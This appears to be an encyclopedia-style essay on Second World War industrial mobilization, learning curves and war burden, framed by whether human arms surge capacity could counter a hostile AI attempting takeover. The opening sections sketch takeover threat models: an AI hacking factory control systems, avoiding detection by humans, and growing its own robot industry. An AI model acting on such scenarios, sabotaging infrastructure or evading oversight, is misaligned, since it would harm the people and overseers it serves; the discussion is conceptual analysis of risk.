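# Wartime industrial mobilization and human capacity to surge production against a hostile AI

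## What industrial surge capacity is and why it bears on AI takeover

Industrial mobilization is the redirection of a country's factories, labour and materials from civilian to war production. A country's surge capacity is how much, and how quickly, it can raise output of a needed good above the peacetime rate. The Second World War is the standard example. The great powers made more than 200,000 tanks and more than 400,000 combat aircraft between 1942 and 1944, most of them in Allied factories (Harrison, 1998, *The economics of World War II*). The United States was still short of weapons when it entered the war in December 1941, but had fully equipped its forces by late 1943 or early 1944 (Cancian, Saxton and colleagues, 2020, *Industrial Mobilization*).

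Some people think this record matters for the risk of a takeover by artificial intelligence (AI). A hostile AI here means an AI system, or many acting together, that tries to take power from humans by force or sabotage. They argue that even if it won the opening months, its advantage might not last, because it would face societies that have in the past multiplied their arms output within a few years.

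The Second World War followed roughly that course. In Mark Harrison's account, German and Japanese strategy and fighting skill beat an economically stronger coalition until late 1941 or into 1942. Then the war became one of attrition, and output and population began to count for more. But the Allies had to delay defeat long enough to win what he calls "a precious breathing space" before they could bring their larger resources to bear, so he doesn't credit the factories alone with the turn.

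The most direct reply to the argument is that a conflict with a hostile AI might end before new weapons arrived. Military planners already worry about this in wars between states. In *What It Takes to Mobilize for War*, a study of American readiness, Todd Harrison (2026) warns that latent capacity will not deter an adversary who expects to present the United States with a fait accompli before it can fully mobilize. The value of surge capacity therefore depends on how long the fighting lasts compared with how long production takes to rise.

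Another reply is that the AI would disable the factories. Modern plants depend on industrial control systems, the computers that run their machinery, and an attacker who broke into them might be able to stop production without bombing anything. Cancian and colleagues note that civilian firms often have weaker cyber defences than established arms makers, so a country that converted civilian plants to war production would be relying on factories that are easier to hack. How much this matters depends on how many plants an intruder could stop at once and how quickly people could get them running again, by hand if necessary.

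The remaining reply is that even if humans had time and working factories, the AI's own industry would grow faster. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that an industrial sector in which AI systems and robots did all the work, including building more robots, could double its physical output roughly every year. Because it would manufacture its own workers, such a sector would avoid the labor shortage that eventually limits a human mobilization. Binder is writing about economic growth and the power of states, though, so applying his estimate to a war between humans and an AI requires assuming that the AI would control such an industry and could protect it while it was still small.

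The replies also reinforce one another. If sabotage delays new weapons by a year, the war is more likely to end before they arrive, and a rival industry has another year to grow.

### What the argument assumes about the AI

Nobody has shown that a hostile AI of this kind exists, and the scenarios that assume one differ a good deal in what they assume about it. At the strong end, *AI could defeat all of us combined* lists powers that the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined for an AI vastly more intelligent than people. Such a system could hack into human-built software across the world and plan well enough to avoid any takeover attempt that humans might detect and stop. The surge argument is weakest against this opponent, because a government has to notice a threat before it can decide to mobilize against it.

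A weaker AI might reveal itself early, while it still depended on human workers for electricity and computer chips, so destroying human industry would damage its own ability to operate. Binder writes that the factories and machines needed to automate production do not yet exist, and he judges current systems to be "not close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which he defines as an AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost. He also reports that the US government temporarily placed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 because of its hacking abilities. The assumption behind the sabotage reply therefore seems much closer to present systems than the one behind the growth reply.

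The argument also assumes that people would be willing to mobilize and would side against the AI. Todd Harrison counts political will among the foundations of mobilization, along with a country's economy, workforce and industry. Bostrom's list allows for the AI to have human allies, and a government that sided with the AI would give it the use of that country's factories.

### Existing plant, converted plant and new plant

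A country can make more weapons in its existing arms factories, in civilian factories it re-equips, or in new factories. These options take very different lengths of time.

The quickest way to surge production is to use existing plants. American defence budget papers give a maximum production rate for many weapons, which is the most a contractor can make with existing or planned tooling. Cancian and colleagues explain that reaching this rate sometimes means going from one shift a day to three, but that some constraint in the plant often prevents output from tripling. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, annual production of H-60 helicopters on existing lines rose from 19 in fiscal year 2000 to 78 in fiscal year 2008. Extra shifts still need extra parts, and the budget papers list lead times of two months to four years for a production increase.

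Conversion means re-equipping a civilian factory and its workforce to make war goods. It takes longer because the factory needs drawings, tools and training for a product it has never made. How much conversion can contribute depends on the product. *Arsenal in Transition* (Wanek, 2026), a study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a policy research institute, sorts American production in the Second World War into three groups. Military trucks, jeeps and small miscellaneous items came mostly from converted factories. Aircraft, tanks and warships needed a mixture of civilian capacity and new government-funded factories. Munitions needed entirely new factories because few commercial ones did anything similar.

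Converting factories to make the most advanced weapons is probably harder now than it used to be. Cancian and colleagues give the example of stealth aircraft, whose radar-absorbing materials and coatings require specialized, secret manufacturing processes. They find conversion less limited for equipment with a civilian counterpart, such as trucks.

Building new factories is usually the slowest way to raise output, because each one needs a building, machines and workers before it can produce anything. But it lets output grow beyond what existing floor space and tooling allow. A government that expects a long war therefore has reason to start building on the first day, even though adding shifts at existing factories will raise output much sooner.

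The mobilization lag is the time from the decision to mobilize until new output reaches users in quantity. Cancian and colleagues report that in the First World War, American industry typically needed 12 to 18 months to get from an initial order for artillery to quantity production. The United States declared war in April 1917, but output of most equipment began to meet requirements only a few months before the armistice of November 1918, and tank output never did. American troops fought largely with British and French weapons. Todd Harrison estimates that only 10 per cent of the artillery and tanks they used came from American factories. Britain and France could fill the gap because they had been expanding production since early in the war. If a hostile AI attacked every industrial country at once, no ally would have that head start.

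The American build-up for the Second World War began before Pearl Harbor, with naval expansion in the late 1930s and then British and French orders, so counting from Pearl Harbor makes the lag look shorter than it was. The country also had a large, underused industrial base and supply chains that were fairly safe from interference, conditions that Todd Harrison thinks a government could not easily recreate today. CSBA's *Arsenal of Democracy* similarly concludes that American strategy for a great-power war must not rely on the industrial strengths of past decades.

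### Stocks and flows

A stock is a quantity already in hand, such as the missiles in a country's depots. A flow is a quantity per unit of time, such as the missiles its factories make each month. An invented example shows why the difference matters. Country A starts a war with 1,000 missiles and makes 20 a month. Country B starts with 200. In one version, B makes 100 a month from the start. In the other, it makes 20 a month for the first year and 100 a month after that. The table gives each side's starting stock plus all the missiles it has made since the war began, including any it has fired.

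| Months of war | Country A | Country B, no lag | Country B, one-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
| 3 | 1,060 | 500 | 260 |
| 10 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 400 |
| 22 | 1,440 | 2,400 | 1,440 |
| 36 | 1,720 | 3,800 | 2,840 |

In a three-month war, the stocks in A's depots decide the outcome and B's better factories hardly matter, but over three years those factories give B an easy win. The one-year lag delays the point at which B catches up from month 10 to month 22, and B has to survive until then.

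Survival is harder than the totals suggest, because armies use up their stocks. Suppose each side wants to fire 200 missiles a month. Country B, whose new production is delayed, empties its depots in just over a month, and Country A empties its own in under six months. After that, each side can fire only what it makes. For B, that is 20 missiles a month for nearly eleven months, until its new production arrives.

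Analysts relate stocks to flows through replacement time, which is how long factories would need to rebuild an existing stock. Cancian and colleagues calculate that replacing an inventory of 639 Apache attack helicopters would take 6.5 years at the normal rate of 98 a year. At the maximum rate of 144 a year, it would take about 4.8 years, allowing a year for production to rise and counting the helicopters made during that year.

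### Doubling time and war burden

To compare growth rates measured over different periods, it helps to convert them into doubling times. The doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double at its measured rate of growth. If output rises from Q0 to Q1 over a period t, the doubling time T is

T = t × ln 2 / ln(Q1/Q0)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Take an invented drone factory that goes from 500 drones a month to 4,000 in 18 months. Output has grown eightfold, which is three doublings, so T is 6 months. On the same formula the real increase in H-60 production works out at a doubling time of about 3.9 years.

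The formula gives the doubling time only for the period measured, and growth may not continue afterwards. It also doesn't account for the scale of production. A workshop that goes from 10 drones a month to 80 in those same 18 months has the same six-month doubling time as the factory, but it has added only 70 drones a month, compared with the factory's 3,500. Drone programmes and new munitions lines often start from very low output, so their early doubling times can be very short while total output stays small.

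The same caution applies to AI-run industry. If such an industry began with a thousandth of its rival's output and doubled every year while the rival's output stayed constant, it would need about ten years to catch up. Binder stresses that because the automated sector would start small, the whole economy would take several years to double its production, even though that sector would grow rapidly from the outset.

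War burden, the share of national output spent on war, measures a country's war effort. Mark Harrison calculates that the Soviet Union moved 44 per cent of its national product from civilian to military use between 1940 and 1942. The largest two-year shifts elsewhere were 43 per cent in Japan, 38 in Britain, 31 or 32 in the United States, 29 in Germany and 15 in Italy. Todd Harrison puts the most an economy can bear at roughly 35 to 45 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP). That looks low, even allowing for differences in what the two men count, because Germany and Japan probably reached about three quarters in 1944, shortly before their economies collapsed, and the Soviet Union sustained around three fifths with Allied aid.

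A country can devote a large share of its income to war and still produce relatively few weapons if its economy is small. Japan eventually devoted a far larger share than Italy did, but Mark Harrison thinks the difference hardly mattered against Britain and the United States, because the Japanese and Italian economies were both so small by comparison.

### Input-output tables

Making weapons takes steel, and making steel takes coal and electricity, so an order for weapons strains the supply of all three. An input-output table records what each industry buys from every other to produce its output. The economist Wassily Leontief began work on the first American tables at Harvard in 1932 (Kohli 2001, *The Leontief-BLS partnership*). In his table for 1929, car makers produced $5,454 million of output and bought $548 million from one branch of the iron and steel industry, or about ten cents of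 metal for each dollar of cars. With such ratios for every industry, a planner can work out what a large arms order would require from each one, including indirect suppliers.

Government economists first used the method to study demobilization and what would happen to jobs when war orders stopped. American intelligence officers also used a table for Germany to guide their efforts to cripple its economy. After 1945, attention turned to how industry might remobilize. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Industry Reports* (1953) describe the table for 1947, which had about 500 sectors, as part of a programme aimed mainly at improving the analysis of industrial mobilization. The Air Force, the National Security Resources Board and the Labor Department paid for it, until the Defense Department withdrew its funding in 1953.

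In these tables, the Bureau kept purchases of buildings and machinery out of the transactions between industries, because they need not rise in step with output. In Kohli's illustration, a bakery that makes more bread needs more flour but not necessarily more ovens. A planner can use such a table to work out how much steel a tank programme would use. To work out how long the programme would take if it needed new factories, the planner also has to know what equipment each industry requires and how quickly other industries can supply it.

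## How the United States converted its industry to war, 1940 to 1944

Before a government can convert factories to war work, it has to know what each could make. American officers began collecting that information in the 1920s because arms production had gone badly in the First World War. The National Defense Act of 1920 put an assistant secretary of war in charge of planning wartime procurement, and the next year his office formed a Planning Branch to do the work. Alan Gropman, in a historical chapter also titled *Industrial Mobilization*, reports that by 1940 planners had surveyed 30,000 firms, which supplied 70,000 items the Army needed.

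More than 90 per cent of the ordnance contracts that the services later negotiated went to firms in these surveys. That doesn't show that the surveys saved time, since the most capable firms would probably have won contracts anyway. A more direct example, from Tyler Hacker's *How the Arsenal of Democracy Can Get Back On Its Feet* (2025), is the Winchester Repeating Arms Company, which judged that its prewar dealings with the military had cut a year from the expansion of M1 Garand rifle production.

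The mobilization plans were less useful than the surveys. The last one, in 1939, was 18 pages long. The planners always assumed that mobilization would begin on a single "M-Day", when the country declared war. But it began gradually, more than two years before the United States entered the war, and partly to arm other countries, which the planners had not allowed for. In August 1939 President Franklin Roosevelt appointed a board to review that year's plan, and in November he dissolved it. Gropman thinks it would have been too politically damaging for Roosevelt to back a plan that labour and farm groups opposed and that gave so much power to the military. Roosevelt instead created a series of agencies with overlapping powers. It was May 1943 before he set up an Office of War Mobilization that could settle disputes between them.

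Meanwhile the government's own arsenals had decayed. CSBA reports that about 80 per cent of their machine tools were more than 18 years old in 1939, and that the Army expected the arsenals to meet no more than 5 per cent of its wartime needs. In July 1940 the entire American munitions industry could make 12 tons of TNT a day, while one wartime plant in West Virginia later averaged 125 tons a day.

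### Foreign orders and the 1940 appropriations

The first large orders came from abroad. In 1938 Britain ordered up to 250 Hudson bombers from Lockheed, a contract worth several times the company's annual revenue. By 1940 Britain and France had together ordered more than 6,000 American aircraft for about $573 million. American firms lacked the factory capacity to fill such orders, so British dollars went first into building it (Mark Harrison, *World War II*, 2019). The two countries put $72 million into American aircraft factories, which by one estimate brought the industry's expansion forward by a year. American neutrality law slowed this trade by barring arms sales to countries at war until November 1939, and then allowing them only for cash until the Lend-Lease Act of March 1941.

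Roosevelt began the American programme on 16 May 1940, as German armies overran France. He asked Congress for $1.2 billion and called for 50,000 aircraft a year, about 25 times what the country had built in 1939. By July Congress had authorized funds for 24,000 aircraft, and over the following year it appropriated about $12 billion for defence, roughly ten times annual spending in the 1930s.

Contracts took longer, and a hundred days after Roosevelt's request the services had ordered only 343 aircraft. Congress was still debating the legal cap on profits from military contracts and the tax treatment of new arms plants, and manufacturers remembered how abruptly orders had stopped after 1918. Congress eventually suspended the cap and let firms write off a new plant over five years instead of twenty. The government also had not decided what to buy. Gropman writes that nobody told Roosevelt's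 industrial advisers which types of aircraft to produce or how many of each, and that tank designs were still changing.

### Government plants and machine tools

Tax relief was not enough, because banks hesitated to lend for factories that might have no use in peacetime. From 1940 the government therefore paid for most of the new aircraft plants, often through the Defense Plant Corporation, which built factories and leased them to private firms. According to EBSCO's history of the car industry in wartime, this spared manufacturers the debt and the risk of being left with unwanted plants. By the end of the war the federal government owned about 90 per cent of American aircraft manufacturing capacity.

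Some factories were built in as little as 30 days. CSBA finds that most of the new munitions plants were operating before the United States entered the war. Spending on factories first limited weapons output in 1941 but made the much larger output of 1942 possible.

Equipping the buildings was harder. Industrialists who surveyed potential arms makers in 1941 found that the most serious shortage was of machine tools, the lathes, grinders and milling machines that cut metal parts to shape. Car factories had plenty of machine tools, but aircraft parts needed more work and finer tolerances. *Conversion for War*, a wartime engineering paper by Geschelin, reported that the connecting rod for an Allison aircraft engine took 93 separate operations, compared with 25 for a Cadillac car engine's.

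Factories differed in how much of their old equipment they could reuse. Geschelin described car plants that were converting with virtually no new machine tools. But when Ford prepared to make Pratt & Whitney aircraft engines at its Rouge plant, its existing tools met only a tenth of the need, and it had to have the rest built. As tools arrived, materials and later labour became the main bottleneck in aircraft production.

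### The halt to civilian car production

The car industry had more mass-production skill than any other in the country, but it kept making cars until after Pearl Harbor. In 1940 the union official Walter Reuther proposed converting car plants to aircraft production, but company executives and many federal officials rejected the idea. In July 1941 Leon Henderson, who ran the agency for prices and civilian supply, ordered a cut in future car output to save steel and other materials. The Office of Production Management, a rival agency staffed mostly by industrialists, claimed the authority to make that decision. Roosevelt intervened in August and moved responsibility for civilian supply from Henderson's agency to the Office of Production Management. The last civilian cars left the assembly lines in February 1942, about seven months after Henderson's order.

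Accounts differ on who was to blame for the slow conversion. Christopher Tassava, in a survey of the American war economy, writes that executives in many industries resisted conversion because they feared losing customers to competitors who did not convert. A commentator quoted in *Debate; Reuther Plan*, a collection of papers from the dispute, instead blamed the Army and Navy for ordering too little before Pearl Harbor to compel wholesale conversion. The two explanations are compatible, since a company with modest military orders had little reason to abandon its civilian business while its rivals kept theirs. A compulsory halt to civilian production removed this problem by applying to all companies at once.

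Tassava finds that the car companies began to contribute substantially to aircraft output only in 1943, about a year after they had fully converted to war production. They mostly made components, including about 56 per cent of the more than 800,000 aircraft engines built during the war. Ford was the only manufacturer from outside the aircraft industry to deliver complete aircraft in significant numbers.

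### Willow Run

Ford built B-24 heavy bombers at Willow Run, near Detroit. It broke ground in April 1941, aiming to build one bomber every hour. The first complete bomber came off the line in September 1942, and only a few dozen more followed by the end of the year. Output passed 400 a month in 1944, roughly three years after construction began. That was close to the rate Ford had promised.

Poor drawings caused much of the early trouble. Aircraft makers had built in small numbers, and their skilled foremen kept much of the necessary information in their heads. Ford's engineers found that the drawings for the B-24 covered only about 80 per cent of the aircraft and that many contradicted one another. They replaced the original 7,500 drawings with more than 20,000 that inexperienced workers could follow more easily.

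Design changes were the other difficulty. A car factory is efficient because its managers freeze the design and then arrange specialized tools around it. Bomber designs had to keep changing because crews in combat kept finding faults and asking for better guns or armour, and each change could make tools obsolete. The aircraft industry usually finished a standard aircraft in the factory and then flew it to a separate modification centre. This was very wasteful, as the centres took between a quarter and a half of all the labour spent on American military aircraft.

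Ford's Willow Run plant was doing so badly at one point that the government considered taking it over. It took longer to reach volume production than many established aircraft makers did. By the time it reached high output, with impressively little labour per aircraft, the Army no longer needed more B-24s and wanted the larger B-29. Ford still delivered about 6,800 complete bombers, but its experience is poor evidence that a skilled mass producer can switch quickly to a complicated weapon.

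Chrysler did better with tanks. Its government-financed arsenal near Detroit delivered its 2,000th tank a year after the plant's dedication and made 907 Shermans in December 1942 alone, according to the history site Michiganology. A tank is much more like a car or truck than a bomber is, but Wanek finds that tank makers also had to cope with infrastructure shortages and continuous design changes.

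### The Controlled Materials Plan

By 1942 the country had more arms contracts than it could fill. Mark Harrison notes in *Resource mobilization for World War II* (1988) that by the middle of that year the government had issued war contracts worth more than the gross national product of 1941. The contracts competed for the same metals, and officials had no reliable way to choose between them.

Officials had started with priority ratings. In March 1941 the Office of Production Management ordered aluminium producers to fill defence orders first, and over the next few months it extended similar rules to copper, steel and other materials. Ratings work while urgent orders are a small part of the total, but they fail when almost every order is urgent. Suppose mills can supply 100 tonnes of copper, and the Army, the Navy and the shipyards each hold top-rated orders for 50. The mills cannot tell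 from the ratings which 50 tonnes to refuse. If the Army's orders arrive first, a shipyard may end up with steel for a hull and no copper for its wiring. In March 1942 Army officers warned of this sort of mismatch, with tanks without guns and guns without sights.

The Controlled Materials Plan replaced priority ratings with allotments of steel, copper and aluminium. The War Production Board, the main civilian mobilization agency, announced the plan in November 1942 and had it fully working by mid-1943. Every three months, each claimant, such as the Army, the Navy or the Maritime Commission, estimated how much of each metal its programme would need. The board compared the total with expected supply and gave each claimant an allotment. The claimants divided their allotments among their main contractors, who passed shares on to subcontractors, and mills filled orders that carried an allotment.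 In the copper example, the board might give the Army 40 tonnes, the Navy 35 and the shipyards 25, and each would then have to cut its programme to fit.

The board could limit the whole arms programme by controlling three metals, because almost every weapon needed at least one of them. It therefore did not have to ration each of the thousands of parts in a bomber separately.

In September 1941 the board that handled allocations already recognized that rationing would work better than ratings, but more than a year passed before the government adopted the plan. The services resisted civilian limits on their programmes. Donald Nelson, the former Sears executive who ran the War Production Board, did not persuade them to scale back their demands for 1943 until late 1942.

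Output grew most before the plan existed, so the plan could not have caused the surge of 1942. Mark Harrison describes the huge increase in war production during the first year of American involvement as almost entirely unregulated. The plan probably helped output to keep rising in 1943, when spare materials had run out. Steel production grew by only 18 per cent between 1941 and 1943, while the output of combat munitions grew more than eightfold, so most of the additional steel in weapons must have been diverted from other uses.

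### Output and doubling times

The table combines two sets of estimates. Tassava reproduces the aircraft and shipbuilding figures from the historian Alan Milward, who set 1939 output at 100. Mark Harrison reprints the munitions figures from Raymond Goldsmith, an economist who had worked at the War Production Board. The munitions figures cover weapons, including aircraft and warships, valued at constant 1944 prices.

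| Year | Aircraft (1939 = 100) | Shipbuilding (1939 = 100) | Combat munitions ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 100 | 100 | 0.3 (average for 1935–39) |
| 1940 | 245 | 159 | 1.5 |
| 1941 | 630 | 375 | 4.5 |
| 1942 | 1,706 | 1,091 | 20 |
| 1943 | 2,842 | 1,815 | 38 |
| 1944 | 2,805 | 1,710 | 42 |

The formula for doubling time gives the following results, in months.

| Period | Aircraft | Shipbuilding | Combat munitions |
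|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 to 1940 | 9 | 18 | not comparable |
| 1940 to 1941 | 9 | 10 | 8 |
| 1941 to 1942 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| 1942 to 1943 | 16 | 16 | 13 |
| 1943 to 1944 | output fell | output fell | 83 |

Output of combat munitions doubled about every eight months between 1940 and 1943. That is very fast for a large economy, but production started from almost nothing. Growth slowed sharply in 1943 as idle resources ran out, even though workers were still becoming more productive with experience.

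These series are imprecise. By weight, American aircraft output grew 64-fold between 1939 and 1944, more than twice the growth in Milward's index. Milward's separate munitions index nearly halves in 1944 while Goldsmith's estimate continues to rise, presumably because the two cover different goods. In all the measures, the steepest growth was over by 1943.

Production of combat aircraft kept rising, from 24,900 in 1942 to 54,100 in 1943 and 74,100 in 1944, by Mark Harrison's count. But the country missed the targets Roosevelt set after Pearl Harbor, of 60,000 aircraft of all kinds in 1942 and 125,000 in 1943.

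Merchant shipbuilding had a head start because Congress had created the Maritime Commission in 1936 to revive it. American yards had built only 71 merchant ships between 1930 and 1936. Yards working for the commission completed 106 between 1938 and 1940, and almost as many in 1941 alone. During the war the country built around 5,600 cargo ships, so average output after 1941 must have been well over 1,000 a year. The shipbuilding index in the table combines merchant ships with warships, so it is only a rough guide to merchant shipbuilding.

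American munitions output peaked in late 1943 and early 1944, more than five years after Britain ordered its Hudsons, about three and a half years after Roosevelt's request of May 1940, and two years after Pearl Harbor. May 1940 is the fairest starting date for measuring how long the whole economy took to mobilize, because the foreign orders, though large for aircraft companies, were small for American industry. Weapons were reaching the forces in quantity by 1942, about two years after Roosevelt's request. Interwar planners had expected the whole process to take 18 months.

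New designs took longer still. Most American aircraft took two or three years to go from the start of design to the fifth aircraft built, and nearly all then took more than another year to reach the five-hundredth. Design work on almost every mass-produced model had begun before June 1940. The United States therefore mainly increased production of weapons that engineers had already started to develop.

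### How heavy the burden became

Mark Harrison's estimates of war burden show how differently the four main powers mobilized. The figures are percentages of national income.

| Year | United States | Britain | Soviet Union | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 1 | 15 | no figure | 23 |
| 1940 | 2 | 44 | 17 | 40 |
| 1941 | 11 | 53 | 28 | 52 |
| 1942 | 32 | 52 | 61 | 63 |
| 1943 | 43 | 55 | 61 | 70 |
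| 1944 | 45 | 53 | 53 | no figure |

Britain's military burden levelled off first, at a little over half of national income from 1941. The Soviet burden stopped rising at 61 per cent in 1942 and had fallen by 1944. The American burden settled at around 45 per cent in 1943 and 1944. Germany's was still rising in 1943, the last year for which there is a figure.

These figures understate the American effort compared with the British and Soviet ones, because the United States gave its allies large quantities of weapons under Lend-Lease and both the giver and the receiver counted them as military spending. In his 1988 study, Harrison calculated the war effort that each country paid for from its own production. As a share of net national product, it peaked at 54 per cent in the United States, 47 per cent in Britain, 66 per cent in the Soviet Union and 60 per cent in Germany.

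The American economy also carried its burden more easily. By Harrison's figures, GDP in 1944 was more than 70 per cent above its 1939 level. Applying the war burdens in the table to those figures suggests that the output left for everything else fell by only about 4 per cent. The same rough calculation for Britain between 1939 and 1943 gives a fall of about a third, before allowing for imports. Harrison finds that American household consumption rose throughout the war, although Tassava notes that some economists think living standards stagnated or fell.

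Unlike Britain, the United States never had to direct workers into particular industrial jobs. In 1944 Nelson called manpower the most critical factor in war production, but he described the shortages as local rather than general. Demand was also easing by then. The Army and Navy had so many aircraft that they scrapped some that needed only minor repairs. American production therefore leveled off partly by choice, and a more desperate country with the same economy could probably have produced more.

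### The conditions that helped, and which remain

The Depression had left the United States with an unusual reserve of idle labour and plant. According to Tassava, unemployment fell from 8.1 million people in 1940, or 14.6 per cent of the civilian labour force, to 670,000 in 1944. Civilian employment rose by about seven million between 1940 and 1943 even as the armed forces grew to nine million. The country has no comparable pool of unemployed workers today, so a large mobilization would have to take many more people from other jobs. CSBA thinks significant commercial capacity remains available for defence work but is unsure how much deindustrialization would slow mobilization. The United States also had ample raw materials of its own in the 1940s, but Hacker judges that it now trails China in both materials and manufacturing.

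During the war, two oceans kept bombers away from American factories, so firms could build huge plants and concentrate production without much fear of losing them. American industry has since lost most of that protection, and Hacker lists cyber operations, sabotage, and conventional and nuclear strikes among the threats it now faces.

The United States had more than two years to place orders and build factories before it entered the war, because Britain and France had been fighting since September 1939. That warning time depended on circumstances that no country can count on again. After it entered, the United States also had some control over the pace of the war, and it chose to delay the most intense campaigns until its industry was ready.

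Military equipment still resembles civilian goods mainly when it is simple, as trucks are. Hacker adds that arms makers designed most current American weapons for multinational, just-in-time supply chains, which a war could cut. Governments can restore some of the resemblance by choosing designs that ordinary factories can make. A proposed Civil Reserve Manufacturing Network would sign up commercial firms in peacetime and prepare them to make weapons. Wanek expects it to cost less than building new plants. It would also serve some of the purposes of the interwar surveys, the part of the American experience that a government today could most easily repeat.

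## How experience raised wartime output

Some of the growth in wartime arms output came from workers and managers getting better at making the same thing. The learning curve describes this as a fall in labour or cost per unit as the number of units already made rises. Theodore Wright, an aeronautical engineer, published a formula for it in 1936 using data on aircraft:

cost of unit n = cost of unit 1 × n^(−b)

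The exponent b sets how steep the curve is. If each doubling of cumulative output cuts labour per unit by 20 per cent, then 2^(−b) = 0.8 and b is about 0.32. Here is that curve for an invented aircraft whose first unit takes 100,000 hours of labour.

| Aircraft number | Hours of labour |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 80,000 |
| 4 | 64,000 |
| 16 | 41,000 |
| 64 | 26,200 |
| 256 | 16,800 |
| 1,024 | 10,700 |

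The hours needed to build each aircraft fall quickly at first, then more slowly. The fourth aircraft takes 36,000 fewer hours than the first, but after the 256th, the plant has to build another 768 to cut a further 6,000 hours per aircraft.

Suppose this plant has 500,000 hours of labour a month and never hires anyone. If we ignore the time each one spends on the line, the plant completes seven aircraft in its first month and about 29 in its twelfth. If it then switches to a model as unfamiliar as the first one was, output falls back to seven.

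The formula doesn't explain why costs fall. Workers may have become quicker, but the plant may also have bought better tools or lowered the product's quality. A government planning a surge needs to know which of these caused the drop.

### Liberty ships

The best-known wartime case is the Liberty ship, a standardized, all-welded cargo vessel. Sixteen American yards delivered 2,699 of them over four years, by far the largest production run of any class of ship. Early ships each took more than a million hours of labour, but ships built late in the war took roughly half that.

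Practice was only one reason shipyards got faster. Builders assembled much of each ship away from the ways, the berths where a yard lays the keel and launches the hull. The yards were also buying equipment while they built. If a yard installs new cranes while building its first fifty ships, its speedup will look like the result of practice alone.

Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, tested how much experience raised productivity, using wartime records of investment and ship quality from the US National Archives. He found that added capital explains a large part of the rise in productivity, and accounting for it changed the estimated rate of learning. He also found evidence that some of the measured gain came from building worse ships.

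Lafond, Farmer and Greenwald (2020) reached a similar result for American military products in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* They attribute about half of the fall in costs to accumulated experience and the other half to a trend over time that did not depend on how much each producer had made. Planners who estimate a learning curve from wartime data without separating out this trend would therefore overestimate how much experience lowers costs.

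### American aircraft plants

Another problem with the older estimates is that the government preferred to buy from plants that could deliver. Efficient plants therefore got more orders and accumulated more experience, so a correlation between experience and efficiency doesn't show that the experience caused the efficiency. In *Learning by Necessity*, Ilzetzki (2024) tried to isolate the effect of experience using monthly records that aircraft makers had to file.

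These records cover 61 plants and 83 aircraft models. For each month, they give the direct labour hours, including subcontractors' work, in the last aircraft each production line delivered, and the floor space each plant was using. In this data, the lines that accumulated more experience had already been more productive than others the year before.

Ilzetzki solved this by using changes in demand unrelated to any one plant's efficiency. The armed forces decided how many bombers, fighters or transports they wanted mostly on military grounds. In August 1943, for example, the Army lost 60 of 376 bombers in a raid on Schweinfurt, Germany, beyond the range of fighter escorts, which convinced commanders that bombers needed escorts. Total demand for fighters then rose, but the services still gave the orders to the plants they thought most able to deliver. Ilzetzki therefore predicted demand at each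 line from the output of all the other lines in the country that made the same broad type of aircraft.

In the working-paper version of the study, Ilzetzki (2023) estimated that 1 per cent more demand raised a line's output per hour of labour by about a third of a per cent within a year, compared with other lines. Total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined, rose by about as much, so the gain didn't come simply from giving workers more capital.

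Productivity rose more in plants that were already running close to capacity. Ilzetzki ranked plants by how much of the week their floor space was in use at the start of the war. After the same increase in demand, labour productivity rose 60 per cent more in the busier half than in the other half, and total factor productivity rose twice as much. He calls this "learning by necessity", because a plant that is already full can't meet new orders by adding a shift, as one with spare capacity can, and has to find a better way to build aircraft.

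Only the busy plants sent more work out to feeder plants when orders rose. They also seem to have been more likely to replace hand fitting with standardized parts and assembly lines, but the evidence for this, from newspapers and company reports, is only suggestive.

The finding about full plants is less secure than the average effect because plants were not randomly assigned to be busy. The busy plants were older, for example. The finding holds when Ilzetzki controls for age, but the shifts in demand predict orders only weakly in that test (Ilzetzki 2024, appendix).

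It is also unclear how much of the gain was learning in Wright's sense. Large orders increase both a plant's current production and its accumulated experience, and Ilzetzki could not fully separate their effects. Once he held current production constant, the benefit of past experience faded quickly. Either plants forgot much of what they had learned, or part of the gain came from working at high volume and would have disappeared when production fell.

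Even in this industry, much of the growth came from more people and more space. Hours worked and floor space each grew about 2.5-fold after January 1942, while the number of aircraft produced grew 3.5-fold, which implies a productivity gain of about 35 per cent. If output is measured by weight instead, the gain is roughly 250 per cent, because the aircraft were getting bigger.

### The German "armaments miracle"

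Historians have often credited Albert Speer with the rise in Germany's wartime arms output. He became armaments minister in February 1942, and by July 1944 his ministry's index of arms production had more than tripled, while employment in the industry had risen by only about 30 per cent. In the usual account, he achieved this by cutting the number of weapon types, limiting design changes, making firms share know-how and replacing cost-plus contracts with fixed-price ones. Cost-plus contracts had paid firms their costs plus a percentage, so a firm earned more by spending more. Under a fixed price, a firm could keep at least part of what it saved.

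In *Was armament minister Albert Speer really responsible for the German "armament miracle"*, Scherner and Streb checked this account against the state's annual audits of six aircraft firms. They found that the aircraft industry had moved to fixed-price contracts in 1937 and the government had ordered firms to concentrate on a few types in 1938. The firms in their sample were already exchanging technical knowledge before Speer set up committees for the purpose.

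The audits also show that both fixed assets and the workforce grew by more than 10 per cent a year in most of the six firms, which contradicts the idea that output grew from roughly constant resources. Some of the new workers were forced labourers. By March 1944, concentration camp prisoners made up 53 per cent of the blue-collar workers at Heinkel's Oranienburg plant. Scherner and Streb conclude that several years of learning and investment explain the rise in aircraft output better than Speer's reforms do.

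Speer's index made the rise in output look more sudden than it was. His officials chose January and February 1942, when output was unusually low, as the base and left out the growth between 1938 and 1940. The index probably also counted weapons made in occupied countries and aircraft that had only been repaired.

The study is preliminary, and most of the audits stop in 1943, before production peaked. Aircraft made up about 40 per cent of German arms output, but Scherner and Streb don't claim that the rest of the industry followed the same path. The American record also suggests that fixed prices were not essential to raising productivity. Most American aircraft contracts reimbursed the maker's costs and added a set fee per aircraft. Firms therefore had little reason to economize, but their productivity still rose. Unlike the percentage paid under the earlier German contracts, the set fee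 did not reward firms for higher costs.

### Did mobilization make industry more productive?

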